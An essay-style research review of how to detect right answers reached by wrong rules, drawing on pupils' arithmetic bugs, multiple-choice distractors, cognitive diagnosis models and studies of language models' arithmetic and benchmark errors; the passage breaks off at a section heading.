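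*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper calls these errors shared misconceptions, but the counts show only that the models chose the same wrong options.

### One option, several mistakes

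Even in the simplest case, pupils might choose 2/5 as the answer to 1/2 + 1/3 for several reasons. One may add the tops and bottoms separately because multiplying fractions also treats them separately. Another may imagine scoring with one of two shots and then one of three, which makes two out of five and is correct reasoning about a different question. A third may have guessed, and a fourth may always choose the second option.

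*Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) found that the kinds of reasoning in students' written explanations did not match the wrong options in the multiple-choice version. On a question about collisions, common errors such as misidentifying the type of collision corresponded to none of the options.

A model may choose a wrong option for reasons that have little to do with the subject of the test. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 illustrated physics questions that had never been online. They ran each question 30 times per model and read all 1,890 responses. On a question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in all 30 runs, while about 84% of students got it right. The model had misread the picture, but a tester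 might infer a misconception about velocity from its answers. On another question, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97% of runs because the English translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. When the researchers changed it to "attached", the model was right 80% of the time.

Students' errors were spread over more of the wrong options than models' errors were. Because a model tends to choose the same wrong option consistently, a misread word or picture can look like a firmly held belief.

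### Right answers without the question

The options can also give away the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose the answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where chance is about 10%. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, it reached 83%. Right and wrong options therefore differ in detectable ways, but these results do not show that a model relies on those differences when it can see the question.

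Language models can also guess answers from the options alone without being trained to. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20% on the remaining questions when shown only the options, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Removing the questions that one model can guess evidently does not protect a test against a stronger model.

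Ovcharov distinguished reading the options from favouring a position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% without the questions, but only because it answered A to 92% of items and A was right in 29% of them. For a sample of 400 items, he put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracies in the four positions must add up to 1, because they are the rates at which it picks each position. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.01, an average accuracy of 50%.

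To check whether models remembered the test, he also hid a wrong option and asked them to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49% without the questions, reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases. It was no more likely to answer those items correctly from the options alone than other items, so memory of the test probably doesn't explain most of its success.

Elimination is a more likely route. Bechger, Verstralen and colleagues (2003), in *The Nedelsky Model for Multiple Choice Items*, describe a model in which the solver rules out the options recognised as wrong and guesses among the rest. If a solver recognises each of three distractors independently with probability r, the chance of a right answer is

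(1 + r + r² + r³) / 4

Suppose a solver can't work out the answer to any four-option question, but rules out each wrong option independently with probability r and guesses among the options left. On average, it would get 25% of the questions right when r = 0, 47% when r = 0.5 and 74% when r = 0.8.

The fraction question has this weakness as well. The sum must be more than 1/2, and all three distractors are less than 1/2, so a pupil can choose 5/6 without adding anything. This argument proves that 5/6 is the right option, but it is not a sound way to add fractions, because it fails if another option, such as 7/6, is also above 1/2.

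Some cues have nothing to do with the subject. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid a question about which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options: "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". The model correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

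But the models' written reasoning didn't usually rely on such cues. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must be. When they inferred a question on a set of school science items, it matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong. The researchers argue that answering without the question is not always a flaw. That seems right when a model reconstructs the question from its knowledge of the subject, though the researchers could not rule out that some models remembered the questions.

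### Badly written options

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies educators' standards to 12 benchmarks. Its AI judges flag three problems: questions that appear online, shortcuts in the options, and breaches of 19 rules for writing questions. The rules require, for example, plausible wrong options, one right answer, and options that fit the question grammatically.

The tool counts a shortcut only if models answer correctly from the options alone and fail to infer the question. This rule cut the share of TruthfulQA items with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% may be an underestimate, because the tool also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and a model that remembers the options could recall the question too. When looking for shortcuts, the tool's best judge agreed with people on 82% of items, compared with the 64% that a judge would have reached by never flagging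 anything.

Fixing one flaw in a benchmark sometimes introduced another. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a language model, which made the test harder. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the options include both "zero" and "does not change". A model that chooses the second is marked wrong even though its answer is correct. Implausible distractors instead make elimination easier, which produces more right answers reached by flawed reasoning.

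### When the answer is right

The main objection to using distractors to detect flawed reasoning behind right answers is that someone who answers correctly hasn't chosen a distractor. In the multiple-choice DINA example, a pupil who chooses the right answer, 5/6, has all three skills with probability 0.9/1.35, or 67%. The ordinary DINA model would give the same probability if the chances of a right answer were the same, so coding the distractors adds nothing on a single item. Strong models also give few wrong answers to analyse. Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 of the 21 new physics questions correctly in every run.

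Repeated sampling is one way to collect more wrong answers. Tufino and colleagues used 30 runs, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used five on GPQA Diamond to measure how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer. Repetition helps most with items that a model sometimes gets wrong, such as a pendulum question that GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 60% of runs. The distractors it chose in the other 40% suggest what to look for in the correct runs. Repetition helps less when a model is always right. Thirty correct answers out of 30 are compatible, at the 95% level, with an error rate of nearly 10%, and a wrong rule that gives the right answer on that item may never produce an error.

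Another method is to examine the probability that the model gives each distractor. If a model gives 5/6 a probability of 0.6 and 2/5 a probability of 0.35, its answer is correct, but adding tops and bottoms may have had some influence. Liu and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both measured such probabilities, but neither checked whether right answers were more likely to come from flawed reasoning when a distractor also had a high probability. Fei and colleagues also switched off written reasoning, so their figures describe immediate answers. A model that reasons first usually gives the other options little probability by the time it writes the letter of its answer. Some companies also reveal the probabilities of only the 20 most likely next words or symbols.

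The most direct reply is to follow a right answer with a harder item on which the suspected rule fails. Suppose 20% of the models that simplify 16/64 correctly do so by crossing out the sixes. On 16/65, with 1/5 among the options, those models choose 1/5 in 95% of cases and the others in 2%. The probability that a model choosing 1/5 crossed out the sixes is then 0.19/0.206, or 92%, which casts doubt on its earlier right answer. None of these studies of models' wrong options linked items in this way. To do so, a tester has to start from a specific wrong rule and write both items around it.

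## Student misconceptions and the design of questions that expose them

Education researchers have found many wrong rules by asking pupils to explain their answers, including correct answers. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny's class worked alone through printed exercises, and an aide marked their tests against a key. Pupils moved on when they scored at least 80%, and Benny had got further than most of his classmates.

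Interviews with one student showed that he had invented many of his rules for arithmetic. To add or multiply decimals, he ignored the decimal points, worked with whole numbers, and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had between them. This gives the right answer for .7 × .5, which is .35, but for .3 + .4 it gives .07 instead of .7. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put a decimal point in the sum, so 2/10 became 1.2. It didn't bother him that 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5.

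Counting decimal places is the textbook method for multiplying decimals and always works, so no multiplication question could have exposed Benny's misconception. But the only reason he gave for using it was that there were two decimal points, and he gave the same reason when adding.

His test scores both overstated and understated what he understood. When he fell short of 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. He also lost marks for writing 2/4 when the key said 1/2, and concluded that answers can look different and still be the same. He took this too far, and decided that 2 + .3 was .5 in decimals and 2 3/10 in fractions.

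Erlwanger taught Benny twice a week for eight weeks, but five weeks later Benny still said that .3 + .4 was .07. Measuring things made him doubt his rules more than the lessons did. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, came to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30. Benny is one pupil, so his case can't show how common such rules are.

### Errors as small changes to a correct procedure

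In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, when a column added up to ten or more, usually wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191 instead of 4803. His teacher thought for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. Because this sum came from a word problem and the teacher saw only the answer, the teacher also assumed that he had trouble with word problems.

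Their program BUGGY, presented in a better-known 1978 article, treats such errors as small changes to a correct procedure. It breaks a skill like subtraction into smaller procedures, such as borrowing or finding the difference in one column. Most have two or three faulty versions, called bugs. When a bug replaces the correct version, the program gives the answers that a pupil with that bug would give. To diagnose a pupil, it tries the bugs alone and in combination, and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers. For 15300 − 9522, which is 5778, Brown and colleagues list over twenty wrong answers that bugs can produce.

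Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, attribute a bug to a pupil only if it predicts which questions the pupil will get wrong, and the exact digits of the wrong answers, across a whole test. This standard helps to separate bugs from slips, which don't follow a rule. It also matters for right answers reached by flawed reasoning, because a bug that fits the whole test predicts the pupil's right answers too.

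After analysing several thousand pupils' subtraction tests, the researchers were finding few new bugs, though they could explain only a "substantial number" of the errors. They thought many bugs began when a pupil got stuck on a step they had forgotten or never learned, such as taking 1 from 0, and improvised a way to continue.

### Choosing numbers that separate the rules

One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A pupil who does this gets 43 for 85 − 42, which is correct, and also 43 for 82 − 45, which should be 37. The rule works whenever no column needs borrowing, so this pupil gets full marks on a test without borrowing. Reading the pupil's working on such a test wouldn't expose the bug either, because for 85 − 42 the pupil writes 5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 4 = 4, as anyone using the correct method would.

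Choosing numbers at random exposes the bug but still gives the pupil many undeserved marks. If the tester picks two different two-digit numbers at random and asks for the larger minus the smaller, about 60% of the questions need no borrowing. With three-digit numbers the figure is about 33%.

It is better to choose numbers for which the sound procedure and each likely wrong rule give different answers. Another subtraction bug is to borrow ten for one column without reducing the next column by one. The two bugs give these answers:

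| Question | Sound procedure | Smaller from larger | Borrowing without reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 − 42 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 82 − 47 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 82 − 45 | 37 | 43 | 47 |

The first question can't detect either bug. The second detects both but can't tell them apart, while the third does both jobs.

Suppose 20% of pupils have a bug that makes them take the smaller digit from the larger in each column when they subtract. If all pupils get 85 − 42 right, a correct answer leaves the chance that a pupil has the bug at 20%. But if pupils with the bug get 82 − 45 right 2% of the time and the others get it right 95% of the time, a correct answer to that question cuts the chance to about 0.5%.

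Mistakes often go unnoticed when a question uses small numbers. Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* reports that many pupils on this online mathematics platform confuse squaring with multiplying by 2, even in secondary school. Asking for 3² can reveal this mistake because squaring gives 9 and doubling gives 6, whereas both methods give 4 for 2².

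Two wrong rules can also agree on several questions in a row. In a game based on BUGGY, the computer played a pupil with a hidden bug, and teachers set it problems to identify the bug. One team saw that the pupil's answer to 17 + 5 was 13. They decided that when a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of the total. The 7 and 5 make 12, and 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 13. Their rule also gave 15 for the team's next problem, 18 + 6. But the pupil was adding all the digits in the problem, which also gives 13 and 15. The program then tested the team with 21 + 39, for which their rule gives 51 and the pupil's gives 15. Brown and colleagues point out that the team had set problems too similar to the first example.

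The main limitation is that the tester has to think of the wrong rules first. A right answer to 82 − 45 makes the two bugs in the table unlikely, but it is little evidence against a rule that nobody has listed. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, argue that lists written by hand can't keep up with new procedures and misconceptions. Their system instead infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil combined basic skills, and testers could try something similar on language models' errors.

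### Right answers with a visible misconception

Pupils sometimes get the right answer by flawed reasoning, even on questions designed to diagnose misconceptions. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) uses 20,964 responses to 15 such multiple-choice questions on Eedi. The pupils had explained each answer, in 16 words on average, and experts had labelled the explanations. In 343 responses, the answer was right but the explanation was flawed. That is 1.6% of all responses and just over 2.6% of the right answers. The true share could be higher, because such short explanations don't always reveal a misconception.

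Two of the 15 questions account for 71% of the 343 cases. The paper's abstract describes these cases as failures by AI systems, but they are pupils' responses, counted whether or not a system missed the flaw.

The question with the most cases, 138, asks for (−8) − (−5). Some pupils work out that 8 − 5 is 3 and make it negative because the question has negative numbers, which gives the correct answer, −3. Asking for (−5) − (−8) instead would have exposed the mistake, because the same reasoning still gives −3 when the correct answer is 3.

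The other question, with 107 cases, asks for A in A/10 = 9/15. According to the paper, pupils can reach the correct answer, 6, by spotting that 9 − 3 = 6 or by cross-multiplying mechanically. Subtracting 3 is a wrong rule, and changing the 9 to 12 would expose it, because the rule would give 9 when the correct answer is 8. But cross-multiplying works on every question of this kind, so no change of numbers will expose a pupil who may not understand why it works. If the experts marked some pupils down just for cross-multiplying, the count of 107 is too high as a measure of how many used a wrong rule.

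The data don't show that procedural questions are especially prone to flawed successes. Both of these questions test procedures, but without them, the remaining procedural questions had about the same rate of such cases as the conceptual ones. The question 2y = 24 had hardly any. A pupil who reads 2y as a two-digit number beginning with 2 would answer 4 instead of the correct answer, 12.

### How well AI judges spot them

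Imran and Bulathwela also tested whether AI systems could find the flawed explanations. The systems judged pupils' reasoning, so the results don't show how often language models themselves reach right answers by flawed reasoning.

Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the flawed explanations behind right answers and accepted 94% of the sound ones. T5-small, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on Eedi responses, caught 57%. Two Llama models caught about as many as Gemini but rejected 32% and 45% of the sound explanations. The test set had only 61 right answers with flawed explanations, so the detection rates are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

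Imran and Bulathwela (2026, *The Correct Answer Trap*) ran a follow-up in which the language models could mark an explanation as too brief to judge and also received a mark scheme describing the expected method. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and the test set's 2,221 sound and 61 flawed explanations.

| System | Flawed explanations caught | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | False alarms per flaw caught |
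|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained on Eedi data) | 57% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 8.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 18.0% | 7.8 |

Gemini responded to another 18% of the flawed explanations with a request for clarification, and Gemma did so for another 11%. The human experts hadn't identified a specific misconception in most of Gemma's cases either.

BERT, a small model from 2018, missed the most flaws, but most of its flags were correct. It was trained on other pupils' answers to the same 15 questions, so it might do much worse on new questions. When it missed a flaw, it tended to rely more on the pupil's answer than on the explanation.

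The original study reports about 4.3 false alarms per flaw caught for Gemini, and the follow-up reports about 8 for Gemma. These figures aren't comparable. The 4.3 seems to come from applying a 6% false-alarm rate to all other responses, including wrong answers, which the answer key has already caught. Among right answers alone, Gemini would raise about 2.6 false alarms per flaw caught.

The mark scheme didn't help Gemma catch more flaws. Without it, though, Gemma wrongly flagged 25% of the sound explanations instead of 18%.

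Imran and Bulathwela also gave Gemini competition mathematics solutions that language models had written and people had checked for errors. Gemini caught 93.5% of the faulty solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers. This fits Yeadon and colleagues' finding that a correct answer can make AI judges more lenient.

A flag is more useful if the tester follows it up. The follow-up paper proposes that a tutoring program should respond to a suspicious explanation by posing a new problem on which the suspected misconception gives a wrong answer. A pupil flagged by mistake would then have one extra question to answer. The researchers have generated such problems for seven cases but have not yet tried them on pupils.

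### Wrong rules as computer programs

Writing such questions by hand is slow. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 wrong rules from 67 education sources into short programs. Each rule has question templates, 498 in all, and for every question the software works out the correct solution and the one a pupil using the wrong rule would write. It also restricts the numbers so that the wrong rule applies. For example, if the rule is about borrowing in subtraction, it picks digits that require the pupil to borrow.

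Some wrong rules give the right answer by luck much more often than others. One rule in the library always divides the larger number by the smaller, so 4 cookies shared among 6 children gives 1.5 each. This rule is right whenever the larger number is the one being divided. Another rule takes √(a² + b²) to be a + b, which is never right for positive numbers. A badly designed test is therefore much more likely to miss the first rule.

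Chen and colleagues used the library to test whether language models can predict pupils' mistakes. In one task, a model is given a pupil's answer of 13 for √(x² + 25) at x = 8. It must then predict the pupil's answer to a different-looking question, such as the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north. The expected prediction is 11, although the true distance is about 8.5.

These are the averages for nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters:

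| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 65.7% |
| Predict the pupil's answer to a similar question | 56.1% |
| Predict the pupil's answer to a different-looking question | 40.5% |
| The same, after also seeing the pupil's steps | 46.5% |
| Apply a wrong rule from a description in words | 32.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models' ability to do mathematics doesn't carry over to predicting how a pupil will get it wrong. The models may have been trained to correct mistakes, which could make them less likely to imitate one. A description of a misconception can also leave some doubt about exactly where the pupil's rule applies.

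The first row of the table is odd because these are school problems, yet the 120-billion-parameter model solved 65.0% of them and a 4-billion-parameter model solved 67.3%. Some of the failures may come from unclear questions or from how the software compares answers. If so, the same faults would probably lower the other scores too.

These scores measure how well a model can imitate someone else's wrong rule, not whether it follows one when solving problems itself. The library stores both answers to every question, so a tester could also check how often a model's own mistakes match those of a known wrong rule. They might not match well, because the rules come from research on people.

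To detect flawed successes, the tester would also need questions like 85 − 42, on which the wrong rule gives the right answer. Since the rules are programs, it should be easy to search for numbers that produce such questions. A model that does well on those questions but gives the rule's wrong answers on the others probably used the rule on both.

### Diagnosis models that include misconceptions

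BUGGY looks for a rule that reproduces a pupil's answers exactly. Statistical models allow for slips and give a probability instead. Kikumi Tatsuoka developed an early statistical model, rule space, after working on mistakes in signed-number arithmetic, which is also the topic of the Eedi question with the most flawed successes. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues argue that identifying pupils' misconceptions could make scores much more valid.

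Rule space plots each pupil as a point, with ability on one axis and a person-fit statistic on the other. A pupil who follows a wrong rule without slips produces a particular pattern of right and wrong answers, which corresponds to one point. Pupils who follow the rule but sometimes slip are scattered around that point. The tester works out which rule most probably produced each pupil's position. This can separate pupils with the same estimated ability, because their person-fit scores may differ.

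Tatsuoka (1986) used a probabilistic model of this kind to sort pupils' answers to 38 questions on adding fractions into 34 groups of misconceptions taken from an earlier analysis of errors. With so many groups, some are likely to lie close together on a two-dimensional map. A later book by Tatsuoka adds more person-fit statistics as extra dimensions.

Bug-DINO, which Kuo and colleagues published in 2016, adapts the DINA model by replacing skills with misconceptions. Let α be 1 if a pupil has a certain misconception and 0 if not. Then

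ν = product of (1 − α) over the misconceptions that affect the item

In this model, if the pupil has none of the relevant misconceptions, ν is 1 and the chance of a right answer is c. If the pupil has even one, ν is 0 and the chance of getting the item right despite it falls to g.

The tester has to list the misconceptions that would lead to a wrong answer on each item, and these depend on the numbers as well as the topic. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column belongs on the list for 82 − 45, where it gives 43 instead of 37, but not for 85 − 42, where it gives the correct answer.

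Suppose again that 20% of pupils have this bug, with c = 0.95 and g = 0.05 for questions that need borrowing. A pupil who gets 85 − 42 right and 82 − 45 wrong has the bug with probability 0.19/0.23, or 83%. A second wrong answer on a question that needs borrowing raises this to 99%. The pupil therefore almost certainly had the bug when answering 85 − 42, although that answer showed no sign of it.

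This calculation assumes only one possible bug. Borrowing without reducing the next column also gives a wrong answer whenever a question needs borrowing and a right one whenever it doesn't. The tester can't distinguish the two bugs from right and wrong marks alone, however many subtraction questions the pupil answers, and needs to know whether the pupil wrote 43 or 47 for 82 − 45. Models that use which wrong option a pupil chose, including Elbulok's, keep some of this information.

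A pupil can also get questions wrong through lack of skill. Kuo, Chen and de la Torre (2018), in *A Cognitive Diagnosis Model for Identifying Coexisting Skills and Misconceptions*, therefore estimate both at once, in a model known as SISM. Ma, Sorrel and colleagues, in *A Dual-Purpose Model for Binary Data*, combine misconceptions with a single ability score θ:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = δ₀ + δ₁θ + Σ φα

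The sum covers the misconceptions that affect the item, and each φ is negative, so each misconception lowers the chance of a right answer by its own amount. In an alternative version, any relevant misconception cancels the benefit of ability altogether.

Ma and colleagues tried both versions on the answers of 614 Chinese pupils to 20 multiple-choice questions about heat and temperature, and the formula above fitted better. They estimated that 12% to 35% of the pupils had each of four misconceptions. On one question, able pupils had a good chance of answering correctly even if they had the misconception it was meant to detect. Some of those correct answers could be flawed successes, and others could come from pupils who had the misconception but didn't use it on that question. The model can't distinguish the two cases.

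### What a study of language models would need

These applications all used pupils' answers. The five sets of language model profiles described earlier covered skills or areas of knowledge, not misconceptions. Software shouldn't prevent anyone from trying the other models, since R Documentation's *GDINA* lists both Bug-DINO and SISM among those the package can fit.

There may be too few independent language models to use as test takers. Ma and colleagues cite a review of 36 applications of cognitive diagnosis in which the median sample was 1,255. Thousands of language models are available, but so many are related that they may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent ones. That might still be enough to identify misconceptions. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, the diagnostic model identified all four of a pupil's misconceptions correctly at least 80% of the time on average with 500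 pupils, and only slightly more often with 4,000. The estimates for individual questions were much less accurate with 500 pupils than with 4,000.

Each misconception in those simulations affected nine questions. A study of language models would need a similar number, including some affected by only one misconception. It would also need questions on which the wrong rule gives the right answer, because these can show a model reaching a right answer by flawed reasoning. The questions would also have to be hard enough for the models to make mistakes. Strong models rarely get 82 − 45 wrong, so a study of them would need questions based on wrong rules from more advanced mathematics or other subjects.

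BUGGY's method may be simpler for testing a single model. The tester runs each candidate rule on, say, 40 questions, half of which the rule gets right by luck, and compares the rule's answers with the model's. This needs no other test takers, because the rule predicts the exact answers. If the model gives the rule's wrong answer on 18 of the 20 questions where the rule fails, it very probably used the rule on many of the other 20 as well, even if its written solutions to those look sound.

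## Reconstructing a model's rule from its errors

A tester without a list of wrong rules can try to infer a wrong rule from a model's mistakes. If the proposed rule reproduces the wrong answers, as BUGGY's bugs had to, the tester can look for questions where that rule gives the right answer by accident.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind for addition by three small models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it must account for any carry into the first digit before writing the others. Under the proposed rule, it looks only one column ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so a carry is certain and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. The rule ignores the units, so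 the model has to guess between 3 and 4.

The rule also produces a guess for 256 + 142, where the tens digits add up to 9 and nothing carries. Half the time the guess is the correct first digit, 3, but only by luck. When the tens digits add up to any other number, they determine the carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, so the rule gives the correct first digit for a valid reason.

To test the rule, the researchers wrote new sums of each type. Mistral and Gemma did well when the tens digits determined the carry and poorly when those digits added up to 9. Llama showed the same pattern on six-digit numbers.

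The match with overall accuracy is less convincing. The paper calculates that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. But this calculation treats the 19 possible totals of two digits (0 to 18) as equally likely. A total of 9 is the most common, coming from 10 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the rule should get only about 95% right. The same correction lowers the prediction for sums of four numbers from 87.8% to about 85%. Gemma did better than 95% on 5,000 two-number sums, so it probably had some information about the units. The rule seems to predict correctly which sums are hard but to underestimate how well Gemma does on them.

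### Misaligned numbers and missed carries

Larger models make mistakes on longer sums. In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. They then looked for two kinds of mistake.

The first is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers with one shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the model shifts the first number one place to the left, it adds 5555550 + 123456 and gets 5679006. The researchers counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

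The second is a mistake over a borderline carry. In 11 + 19, the units add up to exactly 10, so the model should carry 1 and get 30. If it omits the carry, it gets 20. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway gets 39 instead of 29. Bie and colleagues call these columns close carries. They counted an error as a failed close carry if the first wrong digit was off by 1 in the direction such a mistake predicts. A random wrong digit would fit this pattern about 2% of the time.

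Failed carries and misaligned numbers accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were failed carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

These tests are looser than Brown and VanLehn's standard for pupils' bugs. One digit can be enough to count an answer as a failed carry, even if the digits after it make no sense. The tests also don't predict which sums will go wrong, though the way models read numbers gives some indication. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also read digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which apparently read one digit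 at a time, usually shifted it by one.

Shifting a number always makes the total wrong, and so does missing or adding a carry, because carry errors in different columns can't cancel. If a model gets a long sum right, it must have handled every close carry correctly, but it may have guessed them rather than worked them out.

### Slips, guesses and wrong rules

If a model's errors are only slips in a sound procedure, its right answers still come from sound reasoning. If it follows a fixed wrong rule, its right answers on similar questions are suspect, and if it guesses, its right answers are luck.

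Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing at each close carry, whatever happened at the others. It then gets all n of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing at each close carry, it will get all 15 close carries in a sum right 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first failure. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, which a constant error rate doesn't predict.

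A fixed wrong rule would produce different errors. For example, a model that never carried from a column adding up to exactly 10 would fail at the first such column in every sum. Guessing doesn't fit well either, because a model that guessed at every close carry would get only about 9% of the study's sums right, while the published error counts imply that the models together got at least 46% right. Most of their right answers therefore probably didn't depend on lucky guesses about carries. *The Shape of Addition*, a study of models' internal computation, also found that carry errors lie near the boundary between neighbouring digits, as near misses would.

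A more complicated wrong rule could still look random. If it failed only on certain combinations of digits that the researchers didn't track, its failures would be scattered across different sums. Repeating a failed sum would help distinguish such a rule from a random slip, since the rule would fail every time. But a slip can also repeat if the model's settings allow little randomness, so the tester also needs to try different sums with the same structure.

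### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also attribute many errors to noise, but not to independent slips. In their account, a model pays slight attention to irrelevant parts of the text. These small inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, and the model makes a mistake when the total passes a threshold. For numbers of length c, the predicted accuracy is

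a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise and q is roughly the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral early. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

When r = 0.004, accuracy stays almost perfect for short numbers and then falls quickly as they get longer. This value of r is close to those that fit addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The last column below assumes independent slips at a rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 10 digits.

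| Length | Accumulating noise | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 digits | 92% | 92% |
| 20 digits | 46% | 84% |
| 40 digits | 14% | 71% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts, and report that treating errors as independent slips fits the data poorly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Google study, which examined carries in sums with a fixed number of close carries. The chance of a slip could be constant within each sum but higher in longer sums.

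Even if the predicted curve fits accuracy well, the errors may not be slips, because a wrong rule can also fail more often on longer questions. Better evidence comes from tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where accuracy fell along the predicted curve even though the prompt spelled out a correct method.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fitted once the model was prompted to split the numbers into digits and follow a set of steps. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model normally uses different methods for sums of different lengths. The steps could have changed its behaviour in other ways, but if the model does switch methods, its errors on long sums reveal little about how it gets short ones right.

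### Consistent and scattered errors

Repeated sampling can be used well beyond arithmetic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). A fixed wrong rule should produce mostly bias. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy.

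The measure can miss a wrong rule that a model uses only some of the time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when each run gives a single answer and the most common answer is correct, the measure counts practically all the error as variance. If a model is right in 18 of 30 runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 12, one wrong rule could explain all 12, but the measure would treat them as inconsistent. A tester looking for wrong rules should also check how often the wrong answers match.

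### Searching for a program that makes the same mistake

Addition has few steps, so researchers can think of likely mistakes themselves. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, automated this for ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples of a grid before and after a hidden transformation, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

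Their method, behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis, starts with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers give a language model this program and one wrong answer, and the model proposes changes to a few lines that might make the program produce that answer. They run each changed program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong grid. They allow up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

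The method found a matching program for 49.1% of people's wrong answers, excluding near misses and answers that just copied a grid from the puzzle. The share was 51.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 54.4% at high reasoning effort to 62.8% at low effort. Trying every possible change to a single line, over 16 million changes, explained about half as many human errors as the method did on the same puzzles.

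These shares are hard to judge without knowing how often the search would succeed on an arbitrary wrong grid. A matching grid is much stronger evidence than one matching digit, but the search can change up to eight lines and is given the answer it has to reproduce. Running it on wrong grids that weren't produced by reasoning would give a baseline.

### Simpler rules and partial matches

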